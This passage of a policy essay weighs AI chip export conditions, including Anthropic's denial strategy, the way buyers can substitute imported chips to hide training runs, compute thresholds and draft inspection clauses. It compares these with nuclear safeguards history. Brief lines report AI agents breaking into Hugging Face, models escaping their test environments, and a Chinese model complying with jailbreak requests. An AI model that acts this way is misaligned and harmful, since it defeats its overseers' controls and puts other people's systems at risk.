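Anthropic takes the opposing view. It competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict, but its argument also concerns safety. In its May 2026 paper, it says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier by using smuggled chips, foreign data centres and "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and imitate them. Anthropic thinks Washington might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against all three.

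Anthropic fears that in a close race companies would release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also distrusts Chinese safety practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When the US government tested models using a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

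In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic claims that a large lead would reduce the harm in the second row. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. In its preferred scenario for 2028, the lead gives Washington "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. But the paper never proposes trading chips for verified restraint, and it does not say how large a lead would be enough or what Washington should then offer.

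Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further towards mutual restraint. In September he called for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and warned that compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates this as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". On that wording, the controls would stay in place during the talks and chips would not be offered.

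This combination makes sense because the American lead shrinks if the United States slows its own developers and China does not. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research will be overtaken unless it finishes first. Chip controls slow the follower without its consent, which gives the leader more time to be careful. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei denied that his support for controls conflicted with his fear of a race, and said he worried about the two countries being equally matched.

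However, a lead of 12 to 24 months only delays the day when a Chinese laboratory can build the system that Americans consider dangerous. Denying China chips neither makes it test that system nor stops it from publishing the weights. It may also make China try harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it comes to believe a race is under way.

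Denying China chips and bargaining over them both require closing the gaps in export controls first. The two strategies differ only once the controls are tight, when Washington must decide whether to relax them in exchange for Chinese concessions. Denial, which is Anthropic's approach, makes more sense if the US lead is likely to last, and bargaining if Chinese chip production is about to catch up.

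### Chinese responses

Chinese officials and scholars responded to the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, three weeks before Goldstein and Salib published. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported their reactions in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. He did not say China would refuse a mutual limit.

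The commentators were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed zero-sum thinking but said AI needed coordination among major economies. Qi describes Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the American lead and notes its call for tighter chip controls. These reactions support Goldstein and Salib's prediction about second place. They also suggest that throttling chip supply, or even threatening to, would confirm what many in Beijing already believe, that pacing is meant to protect the American lead.

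Mark Beall describes a similar suspicion in Townhall. When he told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken over a decade to build towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Boris Babic and Brian Wong object on different grounds in Fortune (2026), calling the "AI race" a misnomer and criticising Amodei for promoting an arms race abroad while emphasising safety at home.

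The two governments have so far agreed on much less than a limit. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in September that neither country was ready to slow down, although they had plenty to discuss. Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which does not require either country to supply chips or admit inspectors.

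## What a condition should cover: exported chips or all compute, diversion or conduct

An exporter selling to either Malaysia or China has to decide whether a condition covers only the exported chips or all the buyer's computing power, and whether it governs where chips go or how their users develop AI. These two choices give four types of condition.

| | Diversion condition | Conduct condition |
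|---|---|---|
| **Item-specific** | BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access | The Diffusion Rule's human-rights guideline |
| **Full-scope** | Empty (the nearest case is the G42 deal, which covered one company) | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement |

Investment pledges and the 25 per cent duty are not in the table because they concern neither where chips are nor how developers behave. An agreement with China to limit training runs would go beside the Secure Chips Agreement in the table, since it would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

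No rule or proposal focuses mainly on keeping unauthorised users away from every AI chip in a country, regardless of who made it. The Biden administration's deal with G42 came closest. The Emirati company sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology in exchange for access to Nvidia chips (Winter-Levy 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*). The deal covered equipment that the United States had not supplied, but only at one company.

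The gap in the table makes sense, because exporters impose diversion conditions to keep their own best products from a rival, and the United States loses little if a Huawei chip in Veldara ends up back in China. An exporter cares about other suppliers' chips mainly because of what someone might train on them, which is a question of conduct. The dispute over scope is therefore mostly about conduct conditions.

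### The substitution problem

If an exporter inspects only the chips it sold, the sale can make it easier for the buyer to run an uninspected project. The buyer can use the imported chips for ordinary work and move the equipment that used to do that work to a project it wants to hide. This breaks no promise, and inspectors will always find the imported chips in legitimate use.

Critics of the US–Indian nuclear deal made this argument in 2006. India was short of uranium, and its power reactors and weapons programme both relied on its own mines. The deal would let it import fuel for power reactors under IAEA safeguards. Daryl Kimball, then head of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, warned that India could then put more of its domestic uranium into bombs. He called this "indirect assistance" in a statement that Rediff reported. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian,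 Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much more weapons-grade plutonium the imports would let India make in the power reactors it kept outside safeguards.

*Atoms for War* (Tellis, 2006) rejected the argument as a "petty canard". Tellis wrote that India had enough ore and was already upgrading its mines and mills, so the shortage would pass. If he was right, India could soon have supplied both programmes by itself, and imports would have freed very little. The two sides disagreed about scarcity, which matters because imports release domestic goods for other uses only if the country would otherwise have too few for both.

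The IAEA's safeguards glossary uses "substitution" for a different exchange, which item-specific agreements permit. A state may ask the agency to release some material from safeguards if the state submits other material of suitable quantity and quality instead. Comprehensive agreements have no such provision because they already cover all the material in a state's peaceful activities. A chip buyer's kind of substitution would not need the exporter's permission, since every imported chip would stay under inspection.

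### A training run on 40,000 unmonitored chips

Suppose a country called Veldara has 40,000 Chinese-made AI chips, which run banking software, hospital systems and a national chatbot. It then imports 200,000 American chips and agrees to let the exporter monitor them. The government moves all of that work onto the American chips and links the Chinese chips together for one training run.

Assume that each older chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Assume also that the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is:

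40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The monitors could account for five-sixths of Veldara's chips and report on them accurately without seeing any of this. The IAEA's findings on India, Israel and Pakistan are accurate in the same limited way.

When Belfield wrote in 2024, a run of this size would have been larger than any yet carried out. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. So on these assumptions, Veldara's older chips could in three months train a model with more compute than most of that year's Claude models took.

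The strongest models probably took more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, suggested 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models. David Sacks puts leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The 40,000 chips could reach the various totals in the following times:

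| Training run | Operations | Days on 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, as Scher and colleagues estimate it | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| A run at the EU AI Act's threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 |
| The upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, on Nesov's figure | 3 × 10²⁶ | 217 |
| A leading frontier model, on Sacks's figure | 10²⁷ | 723 |

Veldara would probably need more operations than Anthropic to train a model as good as Claude. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). A less experienced team would also need chips for months of experiments before the main run. This obstacle shrinks as methods improve and spread. Nesov guesses that the techniques that became available in 2026 cut the computing needed by a factor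 of about three, which would bring a model at the level of Fable 5.0 down to 10²⁶ operations.

The 40,000 chips in Veldara's older cluster are also a small number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The cluster equals less than two days of those shipments. There is also plenty of ordinary work to move. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

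Tellis's objection is still partly right here. Without the imports, Veldara could have switched off its chatbot and delayed some banking software for three months, then trained on the same 40,000 chips. A government that considered the model vital would have accepted that disruption, so refusing to sell it chips would not have prevented the run. Substitution matters more with a government that would like a secret model but won't let its hospitals and banks suffer for it. There are probably more governments like that, and a condition on the imports alone lets them train the model without disrupting those services.

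A full-scope condition would make the hidden run a breach, but someone would still have to find it. Under a comprehensive agreement, IAEA inspectors have to look for undeclared material and activities throughout the state. For chips, this would mean searching for clusters that don't appear in any exporter's delivery records.

As a compromise, an exporter could require each company that buys its chips to declare all its other computing power. This would catch careless buyers, but Veldara could avoid the requirement by giving the older cluster to a company that imports no chips.

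### The weakness of compute thresholds

Any rule about "large" training runs must define "large", and most do so by the number of operations used in training. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ operations. The Diffusion Rule used 10²⁶ to identify the models whose weights it controlled. According to Belfield, regulators use this measure because developers can estimate it before training. Regulators would prefer to regulate by what a model can do, but they often learn this only after training or even after release.

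The trouble is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it would continue to affect only a few systems, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶. Anthropic now wants the opposite. It had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. (In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

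Lowering the threshold brings in many more developers. In October, Sacks wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic with a 10²⁵ threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is exaggerating, but the number of models is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A 10²⁶ threshold would miss most of 2026's Claude models, but with a 10²⁵ threshold an exporter might soon have to track hundreds of models in dozens of countries.

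A threshold is also easy to get around. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers to report their own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A developer can split a run between sites, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and keep each part below the limit. Even an honest developer may not know which runs to count toward the limit. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both keep training their existing models, in which case a single model may come from several runs over a year or more.

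backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most of the proposed international agreements, because they assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to matter. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. That seems right, and nobody has established the amount. If the worst abilities appear only above 3 × 10²⁶, inspectors could concentrate on the largest clusters for another year or two. If a well-trained model acquires them at 10²⁵, they would have to find groups of about 3,000 chips.

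*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the number of operations in a training run only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold would lead to notification and tests, and the test results would help decide which precautions the developer has to take. This is a sensible use of a rough measure in domestic law, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company or one model that goes unexamined. The consequences are greater under an export condition, because a dispute about how to count a run's operations could decide whether a country gets its next shipment of chips.

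### Three draft conditions

Proposals for conduct conditions often mention testing, reporting and inspection without giving the words that a buyer would sign. Possible drafts are:

- **Testing before deployment:** "Before the recipient offers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to the public or to customers, an evaluator approved by the exporter must test whether it can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and must send the exporter a report."
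- **Reporting of large training runs:** "At least 30 days before starting a run that it expects to exceed 10²⁵ operations, the recipient must tell the exporter where the run will take place and how many chips it will use."
- **Inspector access:** "Within three days of a request, the recipient must admit the exporter's inspectors to any of its data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and let them count the chips and read the records of large jobs."

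Each draft condition is enforceable only if it clearly defines a breach, an outsider can observe some sign of that breach, and a body exists that can judge it.

A buyer clearly breaches the testing condition if it releases a model without a report. Releases are public, so the exporter can see them for itself. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and it and similar institutes elsewhere could judge whether an evaluator had done a competent job. They could not judge whether a model had passed, because governments have not agreed on a pass mark. The draft therefore requires a report but does not specify what happens if the report is alarming.

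This condition also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally. It would not have applied to the models that escaped their test environments in 2026, because they were unreleased. The exporter could extend the duty to internal use, but outsiders could not see a breach inside the company.

The testing condition is unusual in that it largely avoids the substitution problem. If a Veldaran company publishes the model it trained on the older cluster without submitting a report, the exporter can see that the report is missing. The exporter does not need to know which chips the company used, provided the condition covers all the recipient's models and not just those trained on imported chips.

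The reporting condition looks the most precise, because it contains a number and a deadline. A licensing agency such as BIS could compare a notice with the records of a run without any expertise in AI safety. But to find a breach, the exporter has to discover a run that nobody reported, through power use, chip records or an informant, and it faces all the difficulties of counting operations. If the condition covers only the exported chips, the run on the 40,000 older chips isn't a violation. Of the three duties, this one gains the most from covering all compute and is also the hardest to enforce across a whole country.

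Refusing access is the easiest breach to prove. Inspectors know the same day that they have been turned away, and the exporter can judge the refusal without help. But a recipient could give inspectors full access and still train whatever it liked, so access is useful mainly for checking the other two promises.

Governments and companies also dislike making this promise more than any other. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control, and that when the two sides reached agreements in the early 1970s, each checked the other from outside with satellites and seismographs. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, worried about its trade secrets, lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons. AI developers have similar secrets, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier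 labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can choose these evaluators, however, whereas a Veldaran company would have to accept inspectors sent by a foreign government.

### Why inspectors can weigh uranium but not safety

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they look for missing material and can measure it. The IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

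The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Metallic plutonium or highly enriched uranium would take about seven to ten days, and low-enriched uranium between three and twelve months. The agency uses these times to help decide how often inspectors should visit.

The definition of a breach also helps the inspectors. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities for bombs "or for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to find a weapon or prove what the government intended. Missing material that the government can't account for is already a serious matter.

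The IAEA's model agreement of the early 1970s left its key terms undefined. The agency's technical advisers worked on them for several years and submitted figures only in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The advisers had to propose how much material mattered, how quickly and with what probability inspectors should detect a loss, and how many false alarms were acceptable. But they could already measure the material in kilograms, and the physics of a bomb gave them a rough idea of how many were dangerous.

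AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Computing operations can be counted, but the number that matters keeps changing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

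Anthropic's draft bill uses a test based on harm instead. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the test is whether a model threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Investigators could apply those figures fairly easily after a disaster, but evaluators have to predict the harm before release, and two competent ones could honestly disagree about the same model.

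### Checking procedures instead

Supporters of conduct conditions can reply that an exporter does not need to measure danger to check whether a developer sent a notice, commissioned a test or let inspectors in. All three drafts depend on this, and much ordinary safety regulation works this way. The early history of nuclear safeguards also supports their reply, since states signed comprehensive agreements and admitted inspectors before the agency had settled its figures.

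Procedures can also use a developer's own promises. Belfield suggests that monitors check whether a company is following its published safety policy. If the policy requires a certain level of security once a model reaches a certain level of risk, a monitor can check whether that security is in place. The exporter would not have to write a detailed standard, but a company could make compliance easier by promising less.

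California is already trying to apply a law of this general type, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. An exporter that wanted a ready-made list of duties could borrow from SB 53.

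The reply works for developers who skip a required step, but much less well for those who do it badly, for example by hiring a lenient evaluator or running a test that is too easy. An exporter can reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators, but an expert must still judge that a test was inadequate, and the buyer will answer that another expert disagrees. A penalty as heavy as losing chips is therefore better suited to breaches of reporting and access requirements. A missing test report could also justify it, but a weak one would be a poor reason to stop a shipment.

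Procedural checks could borrow from nuclear inspections the idea of material removed for unknown purposes, if inspectors counted computing time instead of kilograms. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip-hours used by every job, so that auditors can check how a company divides its computing power. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies try to cheat.

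Suppose auditors could achieve the same accuracy for all 240,000 chips in Veldara. The run on the older cluster would use 17 per cent of the country's computing power for three months, a gap that would be hard to miss. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would use a little over 1 per cent, which could fall within the margin of error. The auditors would catch even the larger run only if they knew about the 40,000 older chips, and a condition that covered only imports would give Veldara no reason to disclose them.

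## Whether supply conditions brought states into nuclear safeguards

An exporter that asks a buyer to open its whole AI sector is relying on the buyer wanting chips enough to agree. Nuclear exporters began setting a similar condition in 1976, so there is half a century of experience to judge it by. The condition could have had three effects. It could lead a holdout to accept full-scope safeguards in order to buy. It could deter other states from becoming holdouts. It could also deny help to states that still refused, so that a weapon programme took longer or cost more. People who say the nuclear condition worked often mean only one of these effects, and the evidence for each is quite different.

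### Who asked and who agreed

The Warsaw rule of April 1992 came after a long sequence of individual suppliers adopting the full-scope requirement. The table shows the years in which they adopted it, taken from Strulak, beside the dates on which the most important holdouts signed.

| Year | Suppliers that adopted the requirement | Holdouts that signed full-scope agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Canada | |
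| 1977 | Australia, Sweden | |
| 1978 | United States, Poland, Czechoslovakia | |
| 1989 | Japan | |
| 1990 | Germany | |
| 1991 | | South Africa (September), Argentina and Brazil (December) |
| 1992 | The NSG as a whole | |

The suppliers were most worried about six states outside the NPT that had important plants the IAEA did not inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed. The other three signed before the Warsaw meeting, so the group's common rule cannot have persuaded them unless they saw it coming. (They may have done, since the group had started meeting again in March 1991.)

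The national requirements are a fairer test, and their record is ambiguous. For about twelve years after 1978, the United States and Canada required full-scope safeguards while Germany did not, and none of the six states accepted them. Germany adopted the requirement in 1990, and by the end of 1991 three of the six had signed. The condition may have started to work once the last big supplier joined, or the three may have signed because of political changes around the same time. The Cold War was ending, Argentina and Brazil had recently emerged from military rule, and South Africa's white government was preparing to give up power. The dates fit both explanations, so each case has to be examined separately.

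### Argentina and Brazil

Germany was the most useful supplier to Brazil and Argentina. In 1975 it agreed to sell Brazil a complete nuclear industry, including eight large reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology. It also worked with Argentina on the Atucha power reactors. As long as German companies would sell on easier terms, both governments could manage if the United States refused to supply them.

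In October 1998, Los Alamos National Laboratory and an American contractor brought together Argentine, Brazilian and American officials and scholars to discuss why Argentina and Brazil had changed their nuclear policies. Doyle (1999), in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, reports that most of them thought American policy had only limited direct influence. They gave more weight to the friendship the two governments had built over a decade. The neighbours settled a dispute over a dam on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were still under military rule. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and soon each country was showing the other its secret plants. In July 1987, for example, Argentina's president took his Brazilian counterpart to the uninspected enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

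Argentina and Brazil had never regarded each other as an overwhelming threat, which made cooperation easier. By 1990 both had presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, who wanted foreign investment and less military influence. That November they promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. In July 1991 they agreed to create a joint agency, ABACC, through which inspectors from each country would check the other's plants.

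The suppliers' condition had its clearest effect at this stage. The United States, Canada and Germany did not consider ABACC alone sufficient and kept their export controls. Several workshop participants recalled that a 1989 conference in Montevideo had helped convince Argentine and Brazilian officials that only international full-scope safeguards would end the restrictions. In December 1991 the two presidents signed a four-way agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in Vienna, and it came into force in March 1994.

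Supplier pressure therefore seems to have changed the form of the commitment more than the decision behind it. Brazil and Argentina had already chosen to reassure each other, and without the suppliers' condition they might well have stopped at inspecting each other's facilities. They also bargained over the details. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) mentions side letters with the IAEA about enrichment plants and Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine. Goldemberg oversaw Brazil's nuclear programme under Collor.

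By then, refusing the condition was limiting what Argentina and Brazil could import. In the early 1980s, American diplomacy kept key components from Argentina's Ezeiza reprocessing plant, which was never finished. Washington also blocked sales of high-speed computers to Brazil's state oil company, its space research institute and its universities. These buyers had little to do with the nuclear programme, but they could complain to the government about the blocked sales. In 1990 Brazil sent two ministers to Washington to reassure Congress about its nuclear intentions, and the United States eventually approved the sale of a supercomputer. Exporters were using access to computers as leverage for nuclear commitments well before anyone proposed doing so for AI safety.

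The same pressure had earlier helped to produce uninspected nuclear programmes in Brazil. Germany's 1975 deal with Brazil put all the equipment, materials and information it transferred under unusually intrusive safeguards. The Carter administration fought the deal and withdrew guarantees of fuel for Brazil's first power reactor, which Westinghouse had built. According to Goldemberg and colleagues, this revived demands in Brazil for an independent programme. The air force then worked on laser enrichment, the army on a reactor suited to making plutonium, and the navy on centrifuges. Only the navy succeeded, and it did its enrichment research outside safeguards.

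Some workshop participants even speculated that export controls had reduced the chance of either country joining the non-proliferation system. One guideline in Doyle's summary describes export control strategies as a "wasting asset" because the number of suppliers grows over time. Most participants agreed with the Argentine and Brazilian officials that the outcome was their own governments' choice. Those officials had an obvious reason to describe it that way, but the American officials present had no such reason to play down what the US government had achieved.

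Goldemberg and colleagues doubt that denying nuclear technology to a determined government can ultimately stop it, but they think denial can slow a programme until domestic politics changes. That seems about right for Brazil, where the controls delayed the work and raised its cost, and an elected government then had less to give up.

### South Africa

South Africa offers less support for the condition. Its government already had finished bombs and its own supply of enriched uranium. When President de Klerk disclosed the programme, he said it had ended because of the ceasefire in Angola, the agreed withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops, the independence of Namibia and the end of the Cold War. South Africa no longer faced the threat for which it had built the bombs.

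Goldemberg and colleagues add that white leaders did not want to pass the weapons on to a black government, a motive de Klerk did not publicize. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* also treats South Africa mainly as a case of regime change. Isolation must have made the decision more attractive, since the country wanted to resume normal trade and diplomacy. But restrictions on reactor exports were a small part of that isolation compared with the wider sanctions against apartheid. The Y Plant also stopped producing highly enriched uranium in November 1989, before Germany changed its policy.

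### The three that refused

India, Pakistan and Israel had stronger security motives than Argentina or Brazil, and each had found some other way to get what it needed.

India acquired nuclear technology early by using competition between suppliers. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) traces the negotiations using archives in several countries. In the 1950s India let Britain, France, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union each believe that a rival might win its business. Britain provided the design of India's first research reactor, Canada supplied a second, CIRUS, and an American firm helped design a plant for separating plutonium. By the time Canada adopted the full-scope requirement in 1976, India had tested a nuclear device and its engineers could build power reactors on their own. The requirement still restricted India's access to foreign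 uranium and larger reactors for decades, but India put up with the shortage.

Pakistan was more exposed to pressure on its suppliers because it had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1976 the Ford administration pressed the French to drop the sale, which they eventually did. Pakistan then concentrated on uranium enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands and parts that its agents bought abroad. The loss of the French plant blocked the plutonium route for years but did not stop the programme.

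Israel had the least to lose by refusing full-scope safeguards. France had helped it build the Dimona reactor and a reprocessing plant before any supplier asked for them. Israel has no nuclear power stations, so exporters had little civilian trade to offer it.

### The exemption for India

The suppliers eventually changed the condition to accommodate India, a holdout. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. American law and the NSG guidelines both blocked this. Congress changed the law in 2006, the IAEA's board approved a new safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008, and the NSG met in Vienna later that month and again in September.

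The group's statement of 6 September 2008 lists what India had promised:

- to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards
- to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, for the civilian plants
- to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests
- not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it
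- to bring its export controls into line with the NSG's
- to support negotiations on a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons.

Under the separation plan, India would place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already covered or due to be, so the deal added eight. The other eight of the 22 and the fast breeder programme stayed outside safeguards, and India alone would decide whether any future reactor was civilian.

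In return, NSG members could sell India reactors, fuel and other trigger-list goods for its safeguarded plants. India did not have to join the NPT, stop making material for bombs or limit the size of its arsenal. The exemption removed only the full-scope requirement, so sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remained subject to the group's separate policy of restraint.

Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, objected because they wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another weapon, and they wanted to rule out transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test, and the objectors gave way the next day. The final statement has no automatic penalty, but the group will meet and consult if a member thinks circumstances require it.

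Critics such as Daryl Kimball said the suppliers were rewarding India for refusing what nearly every other buyer had accepted. They repeated their earlier warning about substitution and feared the precedent. India had kept its bombs and still gained most of the commercial access available to Argentina and Brazil, which had opened all their nuclear activities to inspection.

Defenders of the agreement replied that India was never going to disarm to buy reactors, so the choice was between inspecting eight more reactors and leaving them uninspected. They pointed to India's record of not passing on its most sensitive technology. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the agreement for bringing India closer to the non-proliferation system. Ashley Tellis and others in Washington also wanted India as a partner in balancing China, a reason unrelated to safeguards.

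The two sides were partly judging different effects of the condition. It had failed for thirty years to persuade India to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and the exemption's defenders were right that another decade would probably not have changed this. But it still put pressure on India by withholding outside help, because India's reactors were short of fuel. The exemption gave up that pressure in return for inspections at eight more reactors and promises that India had mostly been keeping already. The Additional Protocol that India signed in 2009 also covered much less than the standard version. It dealt mainly with reports on exports and left out the wider access for inspectors.

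India's 2008 exemption also caused problems as a precedent. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China continued to sell it reactors, which Gheorghe regards as undermining a key NSG rule. China had supplied Pakistan before 2008, so the exemption did not start the sales, but it made them harder to object to. The NSG began considering India's membership in 2011. The United States and Russia supported it, while China favoured Pakistan, and the question stalled because the group decides unanimously.

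A large buyer of chips could conclude from India's case that holding out can work. India waited until exporters wanted its market and friendship more than the condition. Chip exporters would also be tempted to waive their condition for any holdout that was big enough, and smaller buyers that had accepted it would notice.

### Counting programmes that never began

Case histories of six well-known holdouts leave out governments that considered a weapon programme and decided against it. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for the effect of sanctions on such governments. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, assembled a data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and wrote detailed case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions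 had deterred states from starting programmes but had not halted those already under way.

An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Seven depend on the United States for trade or protection, so the threat of sanctions deters them from starting. The other three have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue after sanctions are imposed. A list of sanctions would show three failures and no successes, although the threat had prevented seven programmes.

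This is a serious problem for anyone who judges supply conditions by the holdouts they converted. India and Pakistan stand out as holdouts partly because they were willing to accept the consequences. But Miller tested economic and political sanctions by one powerful state, which could involve far more than a refusal to sell a reactor. We therefore cannot tell from his results how much the full-scope condition deterred states by itself.

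Two studies by Miller suggest which buyers a condition is likely to influence. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's dissertation, concludes from American policy towards Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat can stop even a weapons programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear power programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

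A threat also has to outlast the government that makes it. In an ISSF review forum on Miller's work, one contributor cited President Trump's rejection of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a predecessor's commitments. The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule likewise raises doubt about whether promises and threats concerning chips will last.

### When the offer of help brought states in

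A supply condition works only if the exporter is willing to sell to buyers who meet it. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join non-proliferation agreements, especially the NPT. She counts Japan, Indonesia and Egypt among the states that joined partly to obtain Western technology. Most major suppliers began to insist on non-proliferation commitments after India's nuclear test in 1974.

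Japan, Indonesia and Egypt had signed the NPT years earlier but hesitated to ratify it. Japan ratified in 1976, Indonesia in 1979 and Egypt in 1981. None of them had to open a secret enrichment plant or give up a bomb. South Korea was in a similar position when it ratified in April 1975, while negotiating to buy a Canadian reactor. The suppliers' terms seem to have worked fairly well on undecided states but badly on committed holdouts.

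Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues that civilian nuclear help makes a recipient more likely to pursue weapons later, especially if it faces a military threat. India is an obvious example. Gibbons thinks such research has overshadowed the treaty commitments that help can secure. The two findings are compatible, since much of the risky assistance came before suppliers demanded full-scope safeguards, and a state can join a treaty to get technology that later makes a bomb easier to build. An exporter that sells chips in return for safety rules faces the same trade-off, because the buyer's promise may improve its conduct, but the chips increase what it could do if it broke the promise.

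### What denial achieved

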